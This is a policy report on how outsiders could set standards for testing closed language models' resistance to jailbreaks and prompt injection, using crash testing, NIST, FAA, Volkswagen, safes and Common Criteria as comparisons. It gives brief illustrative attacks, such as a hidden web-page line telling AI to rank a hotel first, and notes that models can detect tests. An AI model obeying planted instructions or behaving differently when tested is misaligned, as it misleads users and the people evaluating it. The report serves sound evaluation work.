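# Independent standards for testing how well language models resist attack when developers control access

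## What is being tested, and what does the developer control?

The adversarial robustness of a language model is how well the model and its safeguards hold up when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. Testers measure it by trying attacks, such as getting a chatbot to explain something dangerous or turning an email assistant against its user, and counting how often they succeed. Developers run such tests on their own models before release. Outsiders find it harder to run them to a common standard, with results that a buyer or regulator could rely on, because they do not have the systems they are testing.

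A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, working out at each step what should follow the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model. The developer is the company that trains the model, holds the weights and runs the service through which others use it. A tester is a person or body outside that company who evaluates the model. Some developers publish their weights, so researchers can attack a downloaded copy on their own machines without the risk of having an account closed. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), researchers like the Llama models for this reason.

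OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Outsiders reach those models through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. A laboratory that tests kettles can buy a kettle, boil it dry, and keep it in case anyone disputes the result. The tester of a closed model cannot keep a copy of it and has only the answers returned by the company whose product is being tested.

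The answers users get from a deployed model depend on more than its weights. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests. Filters check inputs and outputs, and monitoring looks for misuse across many conversations and can lead the developer to close an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* reports that tests before launch showed a tool for operating a computer could help people produce spam. The company responded with new detection methods and the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts. Someone testing only the weights would not encounter these measures, but testing only through the service makes it hard to see how the model behaves without them.

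The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a pupil might claim to be the teacher to get the answer key from a school's homework helper that is only allowed to give hints. In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in material that the model reads. A traveller might ask an assistant to compare hotels, and the assistant might rank one first because its web page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to do so. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes the two by who the adversary is. In a jailbreak it is the user, and in a prompt injection it is someone else, while the user is trustworthy. (Anthropic also uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks by the user, so the terms overlap.) Testing for jailbreaks requires a list of things the model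 should refuse, while testing for prompt injection requires innocent tasks and documents with hostile instructions planted in them. A model may do well on one test and badly on the other, and a single robustness figure would hide the difference.

### Tests, standards and certificates

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a water pipe. A test method is a procedure for measuring how much pressure a sample of pipe withstands. A performance standard adds the pressure a pipe must withstand to pass. A certificate is an independent body's statement that the pipe met the standard. Most AI testing stops well before certification. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is good for ranking models, but usually nobody has decided what score is good enough, so a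 model that resists 90% of the attacks has neither passed nor failed.

Carnahan and Phelps distinguish performance standards from design standards, such as a rule that a pipe must be copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave makers free to find better designs. For language models, a design standard might require an input filter, while a performance standard would require that attacks of a stated kind fail at a stated rate. A developer could meet the design standard with a poor filter. Their primer also warns against standards that cover the wrong part. For example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element. Likewise, a jailbreak test of a chatbot gives no assurance that the same model will resist attacks when it reads a stranger's email.

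Checking a product against a standard is called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines three types of check according to who does them. The maker's own checks are first-party, checks by someone with a user's interest in the product are second-party, and checks by a body independent of the maker and without a user's interest are third-party. Under a note in the document, work that an outside firm does on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. A security company that attacks a model under the developer's direction is therefore doing first-party testing.

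Many fields divide the jobs of writing a standard, running the test, accrediting the laboratory (formally recognising that it is competent) and enforcing the result. For products used in American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits private laboratories, using ISO/IEC's rules for laboratories and certifiers plus some of its own. For radio transmitters, private bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission issue the certificates and must later recheck samples from suppliers or the market. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent tests of children's products, but the government handles penalties and recalls.

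These jobs are divided partly because a laboratory that depends on makers' fees would be tempted to set the pass mark at a level its customers already meet. The jobs also need different resources, since a recall requires legal power and a test requires equipment and people who know how the product fails. And an accreditor can withdraw recognition from a careless laboratory, which no laboratory will do to itself. The division is not universal, however. ISO/IEC allow the owner of a certification scheme to be the certifier too, and Carnahan and Phelps note that a maker's own declaration is generally used where the consequences of failure are low, where penalties are suitable, or where bad products can be taken off the market. A hosted language model only partly fits that description, because its developer can withdraw it within minutes but nobody can take back any dangerous instructions it has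 already given out.

Language model developers have often done most of these jobs themselves. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The number of independent evaluators has since grown, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still called for someone to set up an accreditation programme for them.

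### What the developer controls

Seven things in the developer's hands can affect an outside test:

- the weights, and so how far anyone outside can look into the model or alter it;
- model versions: which one answers under a given name, and when it changes;
- accounts, which the developer can open, restrict and close;
- rate limits, the number of requests an account may send in a given time;
- the terms of use, which settle whether the test is allowed at all;
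- information about the safeguards, such as which filters are running;
- publication, where the tester has signed a contract to get more than the public gets.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) groups what evaluators need into model access, model information and time. The developer decides how much of each evaluators get.

In practice, developers first control testing through their terms of use, which on their face forbid most of what a robustness tester does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but allow evaluation and benchmarking within limits. A robustness test arguably falls under both the ban and the permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization". SpaceXSI's *Acceptable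 Use Policy* (2026), which covers the Grok models of the former xAI, bans "adversarial prompting" except by official red teams (groups appointed to attack the system) and people with written consent. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that helps people get around safety filters, though Google may make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds.

All four companies allow some testing, and each decides who may do it. The wording of their terms differs enough to matter to someone testing several models at once. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among five providers' terms as of November 2025. There are good reasons for a ban, since a developer watching its logs cannot readily tell a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. But a ban also lets the company under test choose its testers,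 except for those willing to break the rules.

### One test, from account to publication

Suppose two university researchers want to test how well a model resists jailbreaks. They write 200 requests that it should refuse and plan 50 attempts at each. This example uses invented figures to illustrate real obstacles.

The researchers open an account and read the terms. If they ask for permission, the developer knows that a test is coming and may refuse. If they get in through a programme for approved users, they may be testing a different product. Anthropic, for example, offers adjusted safeguards to vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a result from such an account would be weak evidence of how the model behaves for ordinary users. The researchers use an ordinary account and hope that the developer will allow academic work.

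The rate limit allows 500 attempts a day, so the planned 10,000 attempts, 50 for each of 200 requests, would take 20 days. The researchers have a week, so they cut the plan to 10 attempts per request, which takes four days. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that a given request gets through at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, under the original plan, and 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, under the shortened one. The model is the same in both cases, and an attacker with a month would have the 64% chance of success on each request. The researchers cannot lawfully get around the limit, since OpenAI's *Services Agreement* with API customers, for example, forbids it.

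If the developer updates the model on the third day of testing, the results from before and after the change belong to different versions, and an average over all of them describes neither. The researchers may not notice the update. Brundage and colleagues list such updates among the problems evaluators face in practice, along with services that switch without notice to a weaker or compressed model when demand is high. Such a switch could raise or lower the score.

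The developer can also monitor the researchers' attempts. Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days to help monitor for abuse, according to its *Usage policies*. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses allow the company to block specific inputs or outputs without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking its rules. If a developer did this to the researchers, their later attempts would fail and the model would seem more resistant than it is, even though someone else might still succeed with a slightly different attack.

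If the developer closes the researchers' account on the fourth day, after 1,800 attempts, I do not think there is one right way to score the result, and a standard would have to choose. Monitoring is a safeguard, so perhaps the safeguards worked. But a real attacker might have spread the attempts over a dozen accounts, which the researchers are not allowed to do. Anthropic, for example, forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection. Brundage and colleagues point out that a test of the model and its filters may need generous limits and no interference, whereas special treatment would spoil a test of the monitoring.

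The researchers end up with mostly refusals, and they cannot tell which came from the model and which from a filter. If they had known, they could have targeted the weaker of the two. The missing information weakens their attack, which improves the system's score.

The testers agreed only to the ordinary terms, so no contract gives the developer a say over their draft. They would probably have had to negotiate for higher limits or for access to a model before its release. SpaceXSI treats its non-public test features as confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations using non-public access almost always run under confidential, one-off contracts that settle publication rights, among other things. Readers of the published results cannot know what was left out.

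### Three things a standard might claim

Testers could standardise many of the test conditions, such as the number of attempts, the model version and the kind of account. Which conditions they would need to hold constant depends on what the standard is meant to establish.

One claim might be that a model meets a minimum level of resistance, meaning that no more than a stated share of attacks succeed, given a stated set of attacks and number of attempts. A finite test can support this claim, provided that the developer keeps the service unchanged while the test runs. The claim does not cover attacks outside the set.

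A developer might claim that breaking the model takes a stated effort, for example 40 hours of work by a skilled team with API access. This is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a team breaks the model in ten hours, then ten hours is enough, whereas a team that gives up after 40 has shown only that its own methods, under its rate limit, did not work in that time. The figure also goes out of date as attackers learn.

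Or it might claim that the model is secure, meaning that no attack will work. Testing can refute this claim with a single successful attack but can never prove it. If 300 independent attempts, drawn at random from some population of attacks, all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks in that population work. But attackers look for the attacks that work instead of drawing at random. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity makes a weaker claim than "secure". It conveys assurance that specified requirements have been met, and is not in itself a legal guarantee. For a model behind an API, a claim of security would also have to cover future versions that nobody has tested yet.

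## How have other fields tested products they did not own?

Car makers, aircraft makers and face recognition companies hold their designs, source code and most of their test records, much as the developer of a language model holds the weights. Outsiders have still tested their products for decades. They can buy the product, as crash-test organisations do. They can ask the maker for a copy that they can run but not easily read, as the US government does with face recognition software. A regulator can examine the design and delegate part of the checking to the maker's employees, as the United States does when it certifies aircraft. Or the maker can certify its own product and the regulator can check a sample, as with cars in the United States.

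### Buying the product

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation that has rated cars in crash tests since 1995. It writes and publishes its own test methods, and its *Test protocols and technical information* lists the current versions by date. PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reported that the institute favours models with a large market share, though makers can nominate a car. According to its *About our tests*, IIHS buys cars from dealers "just like an ordinary consumer". A maker that wants a test outside the regular schedule pays for the car.

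Engineers run the institute's moderate overlap test without the carmaker's drawings. They crash a car at 40 mph into a barrier that covers 40% of its width on the driver's side. They then measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, read the sensors in the dummies, and check where greasepaint from the dummies' heads and legs has ended up.

Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments and motoring clubs, rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. Since January 2026 it has followed its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025). A motoring club that nominates a car agrees to pay for testing it and publishing the result. The maker must list every variant, and Euro NCAP tests the best-selling one, counting only safety equipment that is standard on all of them. Equipment available only by paid subscription earns no credit.

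Euro NCAP then decides how to get the cars. *The Car Selection Explained*, an older Euro NCAP guide, describes buying up to four cars anonymously from dealers and telling the maker their identification numbers only once they reach the laboratory. Before each test, the laboratory compares the software version on the car's screen with the latest version the maker has declared. Euro NCAP publishes that version number on its website.

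Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* acknowledges that carmakers often sponsor tests of their own models. They want the safety rating ready for launch day, when dealers may have no cars to sell. The protocol therefore limits the sponsor's influence over the test. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. The cars must be production cars that Euro NCAP has picked at random. If inspectors find a prototype part, even one unrelated to safety, Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense. The maker also loses the most convenient way of supplying cars for its next two models. Euro NCAP instead takes those cars from dealers or the factory at least a month after the first customers get theirs.

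Some of Euro NCAP's assessment depends on technical data that only the car's maker has, and Euro NCAP keeps this data confidential. If the maker withholds it, the car scores nothing for that part of the assessment when a Euro NCAP member is the sponsor, and testing cannot begin when the maker is the sponsor. A robustness standard could adopt a similar rule, so that a developer that would not say which filters were running would lose the marks that depended on that information.

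Euro NCAP's rules on retesting are also worth borrowing. A maker whose car does unexpectedly badly may change the car and ask for another test, but it must have found the root cause, satisfy Euro NCAP that the fix is robust, pay for the work, and update the cars already on the road. For a language model, a fix that isn't robust would be a filter that blocked only the exact wording the testers had used.

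Even IIHS supplements its tests of cars it buys with data from manufacturers. Under its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), makers can submit video and sensor data from their own crash tests. The institute checks the data and then destroys it, keeping only summary figures. How much it accepts depends on the maker's record. An established maker redesigning a model that the institute has already rated can submit most tests this way. A newcomer can submit only the passenger-side small overlap test, and only after the car has earned a good rating in the institute's own driver-side test. IIHS accepts no maker's data for headlights or for the newer version of its moderate overlap test.

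IIHS can also check its ratings against deaths. In 14 years of crash data, drivers of cars rated good in the original moderate overlap test were 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure for the driver-side small overlap test is only 12%, though it covers all types of frontal crash. A robustness score would need a similar check, since a model could resist a laboratory's attacks and still be easy for criminals to misuse.

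The published tests have changed how makers build cars. About half the vehicles in the first IIHS tests earned marginal or poor ratings, but virtually all have earned good ratings in the same test since the 2013 model year, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The institute added the driver-side small overlap test in 2012, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, and makers soon did well in that too. But when IIHS engineers ran the same crash on the passenger side, they found that the improvements had not always carried over, so some cars had become safer mainly on the side that the institute tested. The institute began issuing passenger-side ratings in 2017.

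Opening an ordinary paid account without notice is the closest equivalent, for a hosted language model, to buying a car from a dealer. The tester gets the same product as other customers, at least on the first day. The comparison weakens after that because the developer can change the service between questions, and the tester can't see which filters are running. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audit findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Euro NCAP publishes a software version, which would let readers notice when that had happened. To do the same for a hosted model, the version number would need to cover its safeguards as well as its weights.

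### Submitting a sealed copy

NIST tests two main kinds of face recognition software. One-to-one software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate, and one-to-many software searches for a face in a large collection. To enter the one-to-many test, a company must sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). The company cannot enter anonymously, and it agrees that NIST will publish all the results under the company's name. It can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, so it cannot see its score before deciding whether to do so.

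The company compiles its algorithm, which makes the source code hard to recover, and encrypts it before sending it to NIST. NIST promises to protect the algorithm as a trade secret, not to share it without permission, and to use it only for the test and for correcting errors later.

According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST next runs the software on a few validation images to check that it gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the company's. NIST then times the software and stops if it is too slow. Otherwise, the full evaluation follows, then the report and then publication.

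The evaluators do not need to know how the software works. As Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2023), in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)*, set out, one-to-one software has to turn each photograph into a template, a summary of the face in any format the company likes, and then compare two templates and return a similarity score. Suppose that a passport gate accepts any pair that scores at least *t*. Then two error rates matter:

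- the false match rate at *t*, which is the share of pairs showing different people that score *t* or more;
- the false non-match rate at *t*, which is the share of pairs showing the same person that score less than *t*.

Raising the threshold *t* lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. NIST therefore reports a curve showing both rates, since a company could make either one look excellent by letting the other get worse. Language models have a similar trade-off, because a model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

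In this arrangement, the company keeps its source code secret and NIST keeps its test data secret. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* describes this sequestered data as data that developers have not previously seen. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Without the ban on contacting a server, a program could send the test images to its developer or get answers from a better program.

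Scores can leak information too, because a company that could submit a new version every day might learn what the hidden images were like from which changes raised its score. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST accepts one submission every four months partly to limit how fast developers can tune to the test data. The programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, still has the four-month interval, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025).

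NIST has had no trouble finding participants. Companies had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test by March 2026 (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). In October 2026 NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Companies use the results in their marketing. But the tests run on public money, and NIST suspended them when the US government shut down in autumn 2025. Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* called the suspension the most consequential pause for the industry.

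The agreement with NIST does not require a submission to be in commercial use, so a company can enter its best research version and sell another. An airport cannot tell from a published score which of the two it is getting.

A sealed copy of a language model would give outside testers much of what the university researchers in the earlier example lacked. The testers could make as many attempts as their computers allowed, on a version that could not change, without the developer being able to watch. But the developer would have to put the model's weights on someone else's machines, where a single leak could not be undone. The copy might also be incomplete. A face-matching algorithm runs entirely inside one package, while a hosted model's safeguards include account monitoring, which needs real accounts. A developer might be able to package the model with its filters, but the test would not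 cover the monitoring.

### Delegating checks to the maker's staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can fly that long, and crashing a sample aircraft would not tell a regulator enough. The maker therefore has to argue from the design, by analysing what each part does when another fails, and somebody has to check the argument.

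The FAA writes the airworthiness standards. The aircraft's maker proposes how it will show that it meets them, and pays for the tests and analyses. The FAA decides which parts of this evidence its own engineers will judge and which it will leave to authorised employees of the maker, who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the company. At Boeing, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees. The design data stay confidential, but the FAA publishes the certificate, a data sheet, and any special conditions it has set.

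Boeing applied in 2012 to have the 737 MAX certified as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new version had larger engines, placed further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. The software relied on only one sensor. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

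The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

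In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House of Representatives' transport committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Several of the authorised employees learned of this, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

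The transport secretary's special committee defended delegation, reporting in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. That view has some merit, because the people who understand a new flight control system best are mostly those who built it, and an agency that refused their help would need thousands more engineers. But the special committee's defence of the system does not rebut the House committee's evidence about particular delegates. Delegates must be able to report awkward findings without fear for their jobs, and the FAA must know enough about the design to recognise which questions it should not delegate.

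Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Airliner makers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. Before it can delegate findings on novel features of critical systems, the FAA must validate the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves the individual employees of the maker who act on the FAA's behalf, and can penalise a company that interferes with their work. The act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior management and other employees still had different ideas of the company's safety culture, and that some opportunities for retaliation remained.

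This kind of delegation would suit language model safeguards that outsiders can hardly reach, such as account monitoring. The developer's security staff could run an agreed test on the regulator's behalf. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator would have to approve those staff, protect them, and learn of any changes made to the system after the test plan was agreed.

### Letting the maker certify itself

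American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes, and they can sell those vehicles without government approval. The agency has run compliance tests since 1968. It picks the vehicles, buys them with public money, sends them to contract laboratories and publishes the laboratories' reports. Makers hand over their own test records only if the agency asks for them.

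The standards contain detailed test procedures that the agency must follow in its own tests, but makers need not follow them in theirs. NHTSA (2020) restated this position when companies were planning vehicles without the usual controls. A maker may rely on computer simulation, or on a crash test of its own design, as long as the car would pass if the agency tested it. Makers can therefore look for cheaper evidence, but they bear the risk if that evidence is poor. A maker that learns of a failure has to report it and recall the cars.

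A court case from the 1990s concerned how much detail such a procedure needs. An agency laboratory pulled on the rear seat belts of a 1995 Chrysler saloon to see whether the anchors would hold, and they came loose. Chrysler had done the same test and passed. The results differed because the laboratories had put the block that stands in for a passenger's hips in different positions, and the standard did not specify where it should go. The agency wanted a recall of about 91,000 cars. In *United States v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled for Chrysler because the agency had not given fair notice of what it required.

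A robustness standard would contain many such details. The number of attempts, the kind of account and the rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful can each turn a pass into a fail. If the standard doesn't specify them, the developer and the regulator can both test honestly and get different results, and the regulator may be unable to enforce its result.

Spot checks also need time to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator tests one car model in 20 each year, chosen at random, and that a faulty model stays on sale for five years. The chance that the regulator tests it in that time is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. That may be enough if the maker would then have to repair every car it had sold. If a developer replaces a language model after six months, the chance at the same rate is only about 2.5%. A regulator would have to check nearly every major model, which is practical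 when there are a few dozen, or make failure very expensive.

### When the software detected the test

Software can detect an emissions test more easily than a crash test, because the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that checked for such signs, ran the emissions controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs.

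A small study that was not designed to detect fraud revealed the discrepancy. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) was carried out at West Virginia University and commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove five routes in California, covering motorway, city and hilly country roads, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. They also had both Volkswagens tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

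The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the rollers, the Jetta emitted about 0.022 grams and the Passat 0.016. On the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, depending on the route. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the rural climb. Three cars are a small sample, but the BMW's results suggested that the instruments or Californian traffic were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high emissions, and the roller tests showed that the Volkswagens' emissions controls could work.

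The researchers could not tell why the road figures were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and began a recall in December 2014. California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found emissions were still too high on the road. The company admitted using the software only in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen said about 11 million were affected worldwide.

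The researchers did not need the source code. They measured the same car in two settings and found a gap too large to be due to chance, and people with legal powers could then demand an explanation. Testers could similarly compare a language model's responses to equivalent requests sent through a known test account and through ordinary ones. A difference could appear even if the developer did not intend it, because models can detect signs of a test on their own.

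The European Union had been preparing on-road tests since 2011, and the scandal sped up the work. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes with portable instruments, split roughly equally between town, country and motorway. The rules set limits for temperature, route and driving style, so the maker knows the range of conditions but not the exact drive. For diesel cars, regulators at first allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. In 2020 they cut this to about 114 for new types, or 1.43 times the laboratory limit. Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations.

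The EPA instead told makers, a week after its notice, that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. Undisclosed tests make cheating harder, but a maker that failed one could object, as Chrysler had, that nobody had told it what was required. The EPA can avoid this objection by using these tests only to decide whom to investigate. The European method of publishing the range and varying the test within it seems better suited to deciding who passes. A robustness standard could use both methods.

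| Route | Who writes the method | Who picks the sample | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester buys the product (IIHS, Euro NCAP) | The tester | The tester | Insurers at IIHS; the nominating member or maker at Euro NCAP | Other customers get the same product, and it does not change during the test |
| The maker submits a sealed copy (NIST) | The tester | The maker | The government pays for the tests | The copy is complete and matches the product, and the maker trusts the tester to guard it |
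| The regulator delegates checks to the maker's staff (FAA) | The regulator writes the standards; the maker proposes how to show compliance | The regulator chooses which findings to keep | Mostly the maker | Delegates can report bad news safely, and the regulator understands the design well enough to know what to keep |
| The maker certifies itself and the regulator spot-checks (NHTSA) | The regulator, for its own tests; the maker, for its evidence | The regulator | The maker for its evidence, the government for the checks | The method is precise enough to enforce, and failure costs more than compliance |

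## How are products rated that must withstand an attacker?

Safes, bank-card chips and antivirus programs have to withstand people who choose where to attack and learn from their failures. A burglar who finds that a safe's door is too strong, for example, can try the side. Testing these products therefore requires a different approach from the IIHS crash test, which sends every car into the same barrier at the same speed, however the last car fared.

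Engineers often guard against accidents by duplicating parts. If two independent checks each fail by chance once in a thousand operations, they will fail together only about once in a million. But an attacker who can make one check fail at will can often do the same to the other, in which case the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies.

*Defeating a Secure Element with Multiple Laser Fault Injections* (Hériveaux, 2021) describes an attack on a Microchip security chip that a cryptocurrency wallet used to store secrets. Hériveaux had no design files or source code. He had already broken the chip's predecessor with a laser, but the same attack failed on the new one, and a tester who gave up there would have called it resistant. He fired more than 100,000 laser pulses at the chip during its wake-up, and worked out from the errors that a well-timed pulse could turn a byte to zero while the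 chip was reading it. One pulse got him past the first check on whether the data was secret, but the chip's power consumption showed that a later step had stopped him. When he used four pulses, the chip reported success but returned the wrong data. He realised that two of the pulses had switched off decryption, so he left them out, adjusted the timing, and got the secret.

No test can cover everything an attacker might try, so the schemes below limit the attacker or at least require testers to report what they did.

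### Safes

UL, an American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates safes by how long they resist people with a given set of tools. Its standard is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). A safe in class TL-15 has resisted tools for 15 minutes of net working time. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, says the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take longer. American Security Safes, another retailer, says in *UL Rated Safes* that two people carry out the attack. They study the maker's drawings first, which few burglars could do. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*.

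For TL-15, the testers use common hand tools and portable electric tools. For TL-30, they have twice as long and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Classes beginning with TRTL add a cutting torch, and those beginning with TXTL add both a torch and explosives. UL (2009) listed ten classes, up to TXTL-60X6, for which the testers have an hour to attack with tools, torches and explosives.

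The "X6" means the testers may attack all six sides. In the plain TL-15 and TL-30 classes, they attack only the door and front face, and UL relies on construction rules for the rest. One rule requires the safe to weigh at least 750 pounds (340 kilograms) or come with anchoring instructions, because a burglar could take away a light, unanchored safe and open it at leisure. UL 687 is therefore partly a performance standard and partly a design standard.

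A TL-15 rating does not cover torches, so it would still be correct if a burglar with a torch opened the safe in five minutes. The rating is still useful to a shopkeeper whose alarm brings guards within ten minutes, but a shopkeeper whose guards take an hour needs a better safe or faster guards.

### Scoring the effort of an attack

Safes can be rated by the minutes they resist attack because the whole attack happens in front of the safe. An attack on a chip may take months to develop in a laboratory and then seconds to carry out in a shop, so Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, scores the effort of both stages. The maker writes a document stating what the product protects and against what kind of attacker, then pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the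 certificate.

The score is called attack potential. The current methodology, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
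| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack does not count as exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the maker shares it under a non-disclosure agreement and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many samples the attack uses up, and the risk of detection. Evaluators may choose a value between two rows when an attack falls near a boundary.

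The total determines which level of resistance the product can still claim. The levels run from VAN.1 to VAN.5, with VAN standing for vulnerability analysis:

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

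One successful attack is enough to fail a product. If the maker claims VAN.5 and the evaluators find an attack worth 21 points, the product fails, however many other attacks it resisted. An average across attacks would be misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works.

The level also determines how thoroughly the evaluators search for weaknesses. At VAN.1 they search public sources for known ones. From VAN.3 upwards that search should include conference papers and university theses. At VAN.4 and VAN.5 the evaluators also work through the design documents using a method they set out in advance.

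The methodology includes an example of an attack that needs little more than patience. A terminal accepts PINs of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 combinations without repeats, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Finding the right PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this with no special equipment, and the attack scores a single point under the methodology.

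The Common Criteria describe the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allow them to be changed to suit the technology. The methodology also warns that several weaknesses with high scores may be easier to exploit together than any of them alone. The scores are the agreed judgement of professional evaluators, and they are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how long an attack will take.

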